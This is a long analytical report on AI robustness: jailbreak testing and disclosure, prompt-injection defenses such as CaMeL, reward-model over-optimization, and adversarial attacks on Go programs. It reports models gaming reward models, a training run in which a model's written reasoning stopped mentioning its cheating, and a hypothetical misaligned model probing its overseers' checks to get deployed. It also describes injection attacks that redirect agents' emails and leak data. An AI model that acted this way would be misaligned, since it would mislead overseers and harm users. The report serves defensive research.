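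More importantly, every attack was fixed in advance. The team left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's responses because they cost more to run, though it noted that these can work particularly well against the most robust systems. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The results are therefore strong evidence against the two weaker models and only modest evidence for the two stronger ones.

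The differences seem to come from effort more than from the models' general ability. Timm and colleagues credit the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered protections. Davies found that models' scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Newer models are not always safer. The biological jailbreaks that the expert found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5.

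Other organizations have since begun public comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, including some disguised with common jailbreaks, and for answering harmless ones. If the index scored only refusals, a filter like Anthropic's 2025 prototype could rank first by refusing nearly half of all requests.

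An attacker whom Claude refuses may try another model, such as Grok, so one company's safeguards reduce misuse of its own model more than they reduce misuse overall.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

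The Commerce Department imposed the order as an export control. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a possible jailbreak of Fable. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also spoke to officials, but about the capabilities of advanced models in general.

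The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. The Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and senior officials had clashed with the company over regulation and military uses of AI. Willison (2026) quotes an article from the news site Axios saying that one way out was to make sure nobody could jailbreak the models. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if this couldn't be done, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

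In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the government's letter contained no details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak.

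The company also said that government bodies, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It had never promised perfect resistance, which it suspected no developer could achieve. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and to detect and stop those that succeeded. It kept customers' data for 30 days for that purpose, which some customers disliked. It argued that companies would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw one.

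If the government's standard was that nobody may know of any jailbreak, Anthropic's last point is hard to dispute, since the UK institute had broken every system it tried. Anthropic's own standard is more practical but leaves a lot to the company's judgment, including what counts as "narrow". Its 2026 filter study called an attack "universal" only if it got answers to all eight questions, while FAR.AI's threshold is 75%. The one high-risk attack on the final filter got answers to at least six of the eight, so it might have counted as universal under FAR.AI's rule.

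The reported method also raises a problem that better filters can't solve. People who defend computer systems routinely find and fix flaws in code, but a list of those flaws is also useful to an attacker. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish defenders from attackers. Anthropic and the government could have agreed on every fact about the jailbreak and still disagreed about whether the model should have refused.

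Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 through Anthropic's service for developers in the week of July 13, so at least some users had access to it again by then. Its return doesn't show whose standard prevailed.

### Can outsiders check protections they can't see?

Layered protections are hard to check from outside. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper to keep the filters secure, and FAR.AI gives the full account of its jailbreaks only to governments, developers and established researchers. This secrecy conflicts with the cryptographers' rule against relying on a secret design. An outsider also often can't tell which layer stopped an attack.

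Secrecy has a better justification here than it did for image defenses. Attackers who don't have the design can't practice in private until an attack works. They must experiment on the live service, where each failure may lead to a ban. But a company that relies on secrecy has to show that it notices the failures. Greenblatt proposed a test in which several teams of biology and AI experts would learn the general design, practice on open models, and then try to put about 50 varied dangerous questions to the real system. The protections would pass only if each team had a very high chance of getting caught.

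The published tests (Anthropic's bounty, its public demo and FAR.AI's leaderboard) measured how often attacks got past the safeguards, not how soon the company would have stopped the attacker. In the example above, most of the protection came from the limit of 20 attempts, which is also the part outsiders have tested least.

One stated goal of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to test whether the company's monitoring detects jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, participants needed an invitation when the bounty moved to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but the company also accepted reports of certain universal jailbreaks found on public forums.

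Researchers without such an arrangement have a harder time. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that people who discover a jailbreak lack a safe and reliable way to tell the company, and that AI needs the kind of reporting system that computer security built decades ago. The lack of such a system also limits how fast a company can repair its filters, because it can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about.

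Outsiders can still learn a good deal about safeguards without inside access. FAR.AI needed no secret information to show that two companies' safeguards were weak. Outside testing is much worse at showing that safeguards are strong, but it is some evidence of strength when skilled people repeatedly fail to break them. Gleave had worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and, according to The Cognitive Revolution, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defenses against misuse.

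### Models that anyone can download

Filters and bans don't work on a model that people run on their own computers. Quick fixes don't either, because the developer can't repair the copies people already have.

In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model. Attacks that required little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every dangerous subject tested. One was a public jailbreak for the previous version, which still worked unchanged. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of the model to write many of the harmful requests for their leaderboard. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in Gray Swan's tests.

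Greenblatt accepted that his plan doesn't cover open models. When a reader raised this in the comments on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, he replied that he hoped to prevent the release of any capable enough to be dangerous. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner says she thinks this is the wrong goal for any period longer than a couple of years. If she is right, filters on hosted models can keep a dangerous capability from most people only until someone publishes a model that has it.

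## Can a system be designed so that a fooled model does little harm?

Ordinary software outside a model can prevent many harmful actions even when an attacker has fooled the model. The best-studied system of this kind, CaMeL, blocked all or nearly all attacks in independent tests. But with its security rules on, it completed only about a third of ordinary tasks. It also can't prevent harm done by text alone, because it works by blocking actions.

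This approach protects AI agents, which use tools such as email or a bank account, against prompt injection. Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions, but Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that this can ever make a general-purpose agent reliably safe. They therefore assume that any model that reads untrusted text may be fooled, and limit what the model can do after that. Tramèr and Carlini, both known for breaking defenses, have turned to designs that don't need the model to resist attack. Both worked on CaMeL, and Tramèr also worked on *Design Patterns*.

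### From the user's request to the action

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL. Willison (2025) discusses one of the paper's examples in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. Suppose an outsider has edited the notes to add an instruction to use a different address.

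An ordinary assistant reads the request and the notes as one stream of text, so it may obey the outsider. CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request but never the notes, and writes a short program like this:

```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
title   = reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
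file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The "reader" is a second model that sees the notes but can't use any tools. It can only return a value, such as an email address, for the program to store. Ordinary software runs the program line by line, and the planning model never sees the stored values.

Willison (2023) had already proposed this division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The division stops the notes from adding a step, such as forwarding the user's inbox. But it doesn't stop the attack in this example, because the fooled reader returns the outsider's address and the program sends the document there.

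CaMeL's designers noticed this flaw and added labels to every value. The labels record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Anything computed from a value inherits its labels, so the address is labeled as coming from the notes. Before each use of a tool, the software runs a policy, a short function that checks the labels and allows or denies the action. One policy might let the assistant send a document only to people who already have permission to read it. The outsider lacks that permission, so the software would refuse to send the document or ask the user.

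The same policy can block the real Bob, who may have asked for the document because he didn't have access to it. His address and the outsider's both come from the notes, so the policy can't distinguish them by source, and the user has to decide which one is genuine.

### What CaMeL guarantees

If the software works correctly, untrusted text can't make the agent take an action that isn't in the plan. If the labels and policies are also correct, untrusted text can't make the agent use a tool in a way the policies forbid. Both guarantees hold even if the attacker completely controls the reader.

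They also hold no matter how often the attacker tries. In the earlier calculation, an attacker with a 4.4% chance per attempt had a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If the software blocks an action every time, the attacker's chance of causing that action stays at zero.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the reader's answers are true. In the example, the outsider could change the document's name, and Bob would get the wrong file if he had permission to read it. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect a user who unknowingly pastes in an attacker's text.

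A fixed plan can also allow too much. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without its policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever tool instructions the file contained. An attacker who controlled the file could then use any of those tools without changing the plan.

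Information can leak in ways the policies don't check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a program that reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times. Anyone who can see the site's access log can count the requests and learn the number.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the labels. For example, a program might set a public marker to "rich" and change it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and CaMeL leaves the marker labeled public, even though it now reveals that the balance is high. Attackers can't simply insert such code, because the plan comes from the user's request, but the gap shows that the guarantee depends on details that are easy to get wrong. CaMeL has no formal proof that its software enforces the rules, but Garby and colleagues built a similar system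 that has one.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. One read job applications from a database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator included a summary of the applications in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in the database therefore reached the messaging agent's planning model, which emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and untrusted data separately.

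### Independent tests

Most tests of CaMeL use *AgentDojo* (2024), the set of simulated tasks described in the section on language models. It has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and team chat, and 629 test cases that each pair a task with an attack.

Tallam and Miller give an early figure of 67% for the share of tasks CaMeL completed, but other teams have since measured much lower shares with CaMeL's policies on. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested its strictest mode on nearly the whole benchmark. Garby and colleagues used the 16 banking tasks, and *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with a rival system, also called SecureClaw, on all 97 tasks.

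| Test | Compared with | Tasks completed by the comparison | Tasks completed by CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | an agent with no added defense | 86.5% | 36.5% | 0 of 108 |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL with its policies off | 67–71% | 37.5% | none |
| *SecureClaw* | the rival system | 61% | 30% | 0 of 629 |

Some of the loss may come from how the teams set up CaMeL. Choi and colleagues added policies that also covered the agent's final answer. SecureClaw's designers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, and they had their own product to promote. But the three results are similar, and they fit what Ma and colleagues found when they attacked ten defenses with AutoDojo, the adaptive test described earlier. In that test, CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

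A score of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence for a defense than it seems, because newer models already resist AgentDojo's standard attacks without one. In Choi and colleagues' test, the standard attacks worked on the undefended agent only 0.2% of the time. The 108 attacks in the table were new, and they passed off false information, such as a forged sender, as trusted data instead of giving the agent instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against the undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies.

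The attacks also succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal mode, which does have policies. Choi and colleagues traced this to a programming error that dropped the labels when the reader extracted a value, and they reported the error to the designers. None of the attacks worked in the strictest mode.

Systems like this have had few adaptive tests so far. *guardscope* (November 2026) counts only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, which used a single attack template. The count seems to overlook Ma and colleagues' work, but even two tests would be very few, given how many image defenses failed under adaptive attacks.

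AgentDojo probably also makes these systems look more useful than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to new information. AgentDojo also rarely includes outside instructions that the agent *should* follow, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Li and colleagues wrote 60 longer tasks with both features, and CaMeL was far less useful on them.

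### Simpler designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for particular kinds of agent. All six share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | can do only what developers planned for |
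| Plan, then execute | the model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | an attacker can still change what an email says |
| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | a document can still get itself wrongly selected |
| Two models | one model plans and another reads | the reader can return false values |
| Code, then execute | the planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | values and text can still be false |
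| Context minimization | the system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | the model still reads the message in the first step |

A customer-service chatbot that only needs to find orders and link to the settings page loses little usefulness with an action selector, which prevents nearly all the harm a fooled model could do. An action selector would be useless for an assistant that has to answer email.

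Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for any agent. Without human supervision, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: reading untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. For example, an email assistant that reads messages from strangers and can search the inbox must get approval before it writes to a new recipient.

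A developer can apply Meta's rule without building anything like CaMeL, but the rule is cruder because it treats all of an agent's data alike. CaMeL can let an agent have all three properties and check each value separately. An agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. One that reads strangers' web pages and can post publicly might spread an attacker's message, even with no private data to steal. Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences and doesn't replace other protections.

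Companies have adopted some of these ideas. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. OpenAI's browser agent ChatGPT Atlas gives the buttons on a web page random identifiers that an attacker can't easily guess. Choi and colleagues tested a similar technique on AgentDojo, where it cut the success rate of their attacks from 49.1% to 28.7% and barely affected usefulness. But they also successfully attacked six agents in public use, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and concluded that current agents don't separate trusted from untrusted data.

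### An easier problem to solve

CaMeL made progress by changing the problem from stopping attackers from fooling a model to limiting what a fooled model can do. Nobody knows how to make a model that never follows a malicious instruction, or even how to define "malicious" for every text. But a program can enforce a precise rule, such as "send this file only to people on this list", every time. The design could also use tested methods from decades of computer-security research on permissions and on tracking where data goes.

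The failures are also easier to repair. When Athalye and colleagues broke an image defense, its designers usually had no way to fix it, because the model still made the errors that the defense had hidden. The fault in CaMeL's normal mode came from a specific piece of code that a programmer can correct. The system may have more such faults, but security engineers routinely find and fix faults of this kind.

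However, the new problem is narrower. CaMeL doesn't make the model that reads untrusted text any harder to fool, and it protects users only from harms that someone can describe as a forbidden action.

### Lost usefulness and the work of writing policies

Many useful tasks require an agent to act on what it reads. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The agent can't plan until it reads the list, and if it follows the list, anyone who can edit the page can control the agent.

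Garby and colleagues' own system, Randori, recovers some of the lost usefulness through better design. Its planning model decides, before reading anything, which untrusted values to accept. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false bill. A rule based on where data came from can't prevent this without also blocking the real bill.

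Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of leading models' performance. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could still trick it into a harmful click. The researchers left out policies because "click here" could mean anything, whereas "send email" has a clear meaning that a rule can check.

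Somebody also has to write the policies, and a company may have hundreds of tools for them to cover. A policy that is too loose lets attacks through, while one that is too strict blocks ordinary work. CaMeL checks each action separately, so it has no natural way, according to Nikolaou and colleagues, to express a rule such as "close every security ticket you open". When the policies can't settle a case, the system asks the user. Willison worries that people who see too many requests will approve them all without reading them.

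### Harm that consists of text

In one AgentDojo test, a user asks an agent to book a particular hotel, but the reviews include an attacker's recommendation for a different one. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that its agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted one, and that AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack. Garby and colleagues note that the same thing happened in CaMeL's original evaluation. Both papers reasonably attribute this to AgentDojo's scoring, since the agent did what the user had asked. But a user who trusted the recommendation might book the other hotel next time.

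Text can do much more damage when it misstates a contract or medical report and the reader acts on it. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning an agent's answers for suspicious content. But an attacker can try to fool the scanner too, which is the problem CaMeL was designed to avoid.

For the same reason, CaMeL doesn't prevent jailbreaks. The attacker is the user, whose instructions CaMeL treats as trusted, and the harm comes from the answer itself. If someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the chatbot doesn't need to use any tool, so CaMeL has no action to block.

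## Which alignment plans depend on solving adversarial robustness?

Alignment plans depend most on adversarial robustness when they train a powerful AI system to get high scores from a second model. They depend on it less when the system learns by imitating people, or when the second model only checks the finished system.

CaMeL made progress by replacing an unsolved problem with one that ordinary software could handle. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini similarly advised alignment researchers not to choose a problem that contains the whole adversarial-example problem, warning that if they did, "you're going to lose". He said there were many ways to avoid this but did not list any.

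### What it means to contain the problem

One problem contains another if any full solution to the first would also solve the second. If someone built a judge model that correctly rated every possible statement about every possible picture, they could use it to classify images. They could show it a slightly altered photograph of a cat, have it rate "this is a cat", "this is a dog" and so on, and pick the statement with the highest rating. No small alteration could fool this classifier. Building the judge is therefore at least as hard as building a robust image classifier, which researchers have failed to do.

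Building a judge that correctly rates only the answers one particular chatbot usually gives is a much more modest goal. Nobody could turn such a judge into a robust classifier, because it doesn't have to rate altered photographs correctly. Whether a plan includes the adversarial-example problem therefore depends on which inputs the judge has to rate correctly, which in turn depends on how hard anyone or anything searches for its mistakes.

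Carlini's warning that "you're going to lose" is also too strong for plans that need only a partial solution. Adversarial training made image classifiers considerably harder to fool, even though it didn't solve the problem. The warning applies best to plans that need a nearly complete solution.

### Main systems and helper models

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI divides a typical alignment plan into a main system, which will act in the world, and a helper model that trains, judges or checks it. FAR.AI worries more about flaws in the helper. If an outsider tricks an aligned main system, the damage may be limited, but a flawed helper can give the main system the wrong goals.

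The danger depends on how able the main system is to exploit the helper, and on how strongly its training or its own goals push it to do so. FAR.AI rated five kinds of plan:

| Plan | What the helper does | Ability to exploit it | Push to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model | scores every answer during training | medium | high | high |
| Debate and similar methods | helps people judge work that is too hard for them | medium | high | high |
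| Imitation | supplies examples to copy | medium | low | low to medium |
| Amplification | answers parts of a larger question | high | low | medium |
| Auditing tools | look for problems in the main system | low | medium | low to medium |

These ratings are informed guesses, as FAR.AI says. But researchers have since tested the first row many times.

### Reward models

Developers of chatbots ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the main system to get high scores from the reward model:

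$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the answer the main system *π* gives, and *r* is the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the system's answers have moved from those of the original system, *π*₀, and *β* sets how large the penalty for moving is.

Without the penalty, this is close to the attacker's problem from the first section, except that the search is for answers that raise the reward model's score instead of inputs that raise a classifier's loss. A high score isn't necessarily a mistake, since better answers also raise the score, and early in training they are often the easiest way to do so. Later, the search starts to find answers that the reward model overrates.

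*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect, called over-optimization. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimized against those models, and scored the results with the gold model. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes, the gold score first rises and then declines.

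For reinforcement learning, the curve has a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

*R* is the gain in true quality, *d* is the square root of the KL distance, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, for example, quality peaks at about *d* = 2.7, with a gain of 1.36. The gain falls back to zero at about *d* = 7.4, and beyond that the system is worse than before training. The reward model's own score can keep rising while true quality falls, so it doesn't reveal the decline.

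The problem remains without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the main system directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods well, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Evidently, the system can also over-optimize against a limited record of what people prefer.

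### What systems learn when the judge is wrong

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small open Qwen and Llama models against reward models from the same two families, and used two stronger reward models to measure true quality. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward did not correspond to a gain in true quality.

Neither of the two reward models checked facts. The Qwen one scored confident detail too highly, while the Llama one did so for displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Wang and colleagues tested the trained systems on ordinary factual questions and on questions about studies, laws and companies that do not exist.

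| System | Reward model | Left factual questions unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before this training) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none (before this training) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The invented details are less striking than they look, because both systems made things up most of the time before training. The reward clearly caused the refusals to answer. After training against the Llama reward model, the share of factual questions the Llama system answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%.

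Yet average quality over a broad set of requests leveled off and hardly fell, which Wang and colleagues credit to the KL penalty, a limit on how far a system can drift. Their results support both sides of the argument about reward models. Training against a flawed judge still produced a system that was better on average, so the method as a whole didn't fail even though the system exploited the judge. But the system failed almost completely on one kind of question, and the average didn't show it.

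In other experiments, quality did fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored medical answers against lists of criteria. The true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the flawed score kept rising, reaching 72%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favor apologies. The model trained with it apologized more and more until training collapsed.

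An optimist can reply that the reward model only needs to score the system's current answers correctly, not withstand every possible attack. When those answers change, people can rate the new ones and update the reward model. The apologies would have been easy to catch this way. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimization, but helps less with each round.

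This remedy also depends on people recognizing bad answers. FAR.AI mentions a robot trained on human approval that learned to look as if it had grasped an object it hadn't touched. If the work is too hard for people to judge, they can't correct the reward model.

### Debate, amplification and interpretability tools

Debate is meant for questions that a judge couldn't settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides who wins. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's tricks. But training rewards both for persuading the judge, so the incentive to exploit the judge's weaknesses is as strong as it is with a reward model. Debate helps only if the judge stops falling for a trick once an honest debater has explained it. FAR.AI argues more generally that methods of this kind protect people from deception only as long as the models they use are robust.

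Amplification starts with a model that imitates a person. Developers let it break a hard question into parts, give the parts to copies of itself and combine the answers. They then train a new model to imitate the whole process, and repeat. The main system isn't rewarded for getting bad answers out of the copies. It does better by asking questions they can handle, so optimization pushes it away from their weak points.

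The plan's weakness is that the copies share those points, so the system is well placed to find them. One bad answer can also spread to all the answers built on it. FAR.AI compares amplification to how Go programs choose better moves by searching ahead. In the results below, searching ahead made one such program harder to exploit but did not fix its main flaw.

Developers use interpretability tools to examine a model's internals, for instance to check whether it is pursuing a goal they did not intend. Of the helpers in the table, these tools are the least likely to be exploited, because the main system doesn't choose its own weights and may know little about the tools. There is also little pressure to exploit them if developers use them only on the finished system.

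That separation is easy to lose. If a tool finds a problem in a very expensive system, the company will probably adjust the training and try again instead of discarding the system. After several rounds, this process may have selected a system that happens to pass the tool's checks. If developers use the tool's output as a training signal, they optimize against the tool as directly as they would against a reward model.

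Training can also spoil a simpler check, reading what a model writes while it reasons, without making the model's behavior any better. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

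### Does robustness come with capability?

The problem would shrink if helpers became robust as they became more capable. Go programs are a good test of this because they play far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could only play legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights.

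The researchers trained an attacking program solely on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so that it would learn KataGo's weaknesses instead of how to play Go well. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained again. The second attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, which KataGo failed to predict.

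This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, it lost 72% of the time. The attacker was otherwise bad at Go and lost to amateurs. Strong human players could learn the attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

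The same group then tried to fix the flaw. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- **Studying the attack.** KataGo's developer added positions from cyclic attacks to its training.
- **An arms race.** The researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds.
- **A new design.** They built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame.

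The table gives the results of newly trained attackers. KataGo already plays at a superhuman level when it examines 64 positions per move.

| Defense | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the attack (December 2023 version) | gives up a dead group, then revives it | 512 | 91% |
| Studying the attack (December 2023 version) | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
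| Studying the attack (May 2024 version) | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race | cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Arms race | the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New design | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Each trained defense worked against the attacks it had seen. The first never lost to the original attacker, and the arms-race defender lost only a few percent of games to earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but they then found new attacks with a fraction of the computation used for the defense. Further training brought the original attacker's win rate against the first defense back up to 92%. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, which people can easily counter once they have learned to spot it.

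The defenses still made attacks harder. One attacker beat the arms-race defender 81% of the time at a low search setting but almost always lost at a higher one. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's own summary, reports that the 65% in the second row fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

Go should have been a favorable case for robustness. The attacker has few possible moves, the game is inherently adversarial, and Go programs, unlike image classifiers, don't have to give up ordinary skill to become robust. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate team that won 65% of games against a copy of another program, AlphaZero, which may have been playing at a superhuman level.

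The results show that superhuman skill doesn't guarantee robustness, even in a narrow field. They are weaker evidence about general AI systems. Go programs learn by playing against themselves, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this leaves them with blind spots that more varied opponents might expose. A language model learns from a much wider range of material.

Recent language models don't show a steady trend either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, and 8.19% against its update, Fable 5.1. Part of the increase came from Fable 5.1 answering more of the prompts. But one simple attack based on persuasion also worked more often among the prompts the models answered.

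In a 2023 essay, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be. By "solved", it meant only that attackers couldn't cause a catastrophe in practice. These guesses predate the current generation of models, but they explain why the helpers matter so much to FAR.AI. They imply an 80% chance that developers would have to align very powerful systems using helpers that are still exploitable.

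### The argument from the worst case

Carlini's advice also rests on the argument, mentioned in the first section, that robustness to a capable attacker is enough to rule out accidental failures, because the attacker could also cause any failure that could happen by chance. For example, if someone deliberately trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model won't deceive them by accident.

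In practice, testers can show only that the attackers they tried have failed, and their results cover only the kinds of changes those attackers could make. A digit classifier that withstood small changes to each pixel failed when someone drew a line across the picture, and a stray pen mark could also make it fail. Robustness doesn't ensure that the goal is right, either. A reward model that no answer could fool would still reproduce any mistakes in the human ratings it learned from.

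The argument doesn't show that a model must be robust to behave as intended. A model that an attacker can fool may behave well for years if nobody is searching for its mistakes. Ordinary image classifiers, for instance, do well on unaltered pictures, and KataGo beat professionals even though it could lose to a program that amateurs can beat.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports this by training a language model against deliberately flawed judges while an exact judge tracked the true score. The model learned to exploit a judge's error only if the judge was too generous toward outputs the model could already produce. When one judge gave scores far below the true ones, the model still improved from 0.73 to between 0.84 and 0.88 in two runs, about as much as with the exact judge. Wang and colleagues found something similar with flattery. Their reward models neither penalized nor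 rewarded a system for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and this behavior did not increase.

The best reply is that a capable misaligned model may itself search for the helper's rare mistakes. It might work out that it is being tested and look for ways to pass in order to be deployed. It would then be a very skilled and patient attacker, and the mistakes would matter even if no person ever looked for them.

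Such a model may not need to practice on the helper. Attacks often transfer from one model to another, and the Go attack won about 3% of games against two programs it had never played. That rate is low, but FAR.AI notes that human professionals do worse. The rate can rise quickly with a few practice games. A Go player on FAR.AI's team adapted the attack by trial and error and was soon beating one of those programs often.

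This reply assumes that the model is already misaligned, so it shows only that robustness is necessary for plans that rely on a helper to catch a hostile model. Plans that prevent a model from becoming hostile may also need robustness, because the most common way to do this is to train the model against a reward model. Training can find outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, even if the model being trained has no bad intentions.

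### Ways to need less robustness

FAR.AI prefers "fault-tolerant alignment", which means designing a plan that still works when the helper makes mistakes. It thinks fewer people work on this than on robustness itself, and that it may be easier. Each known method has a drawback.

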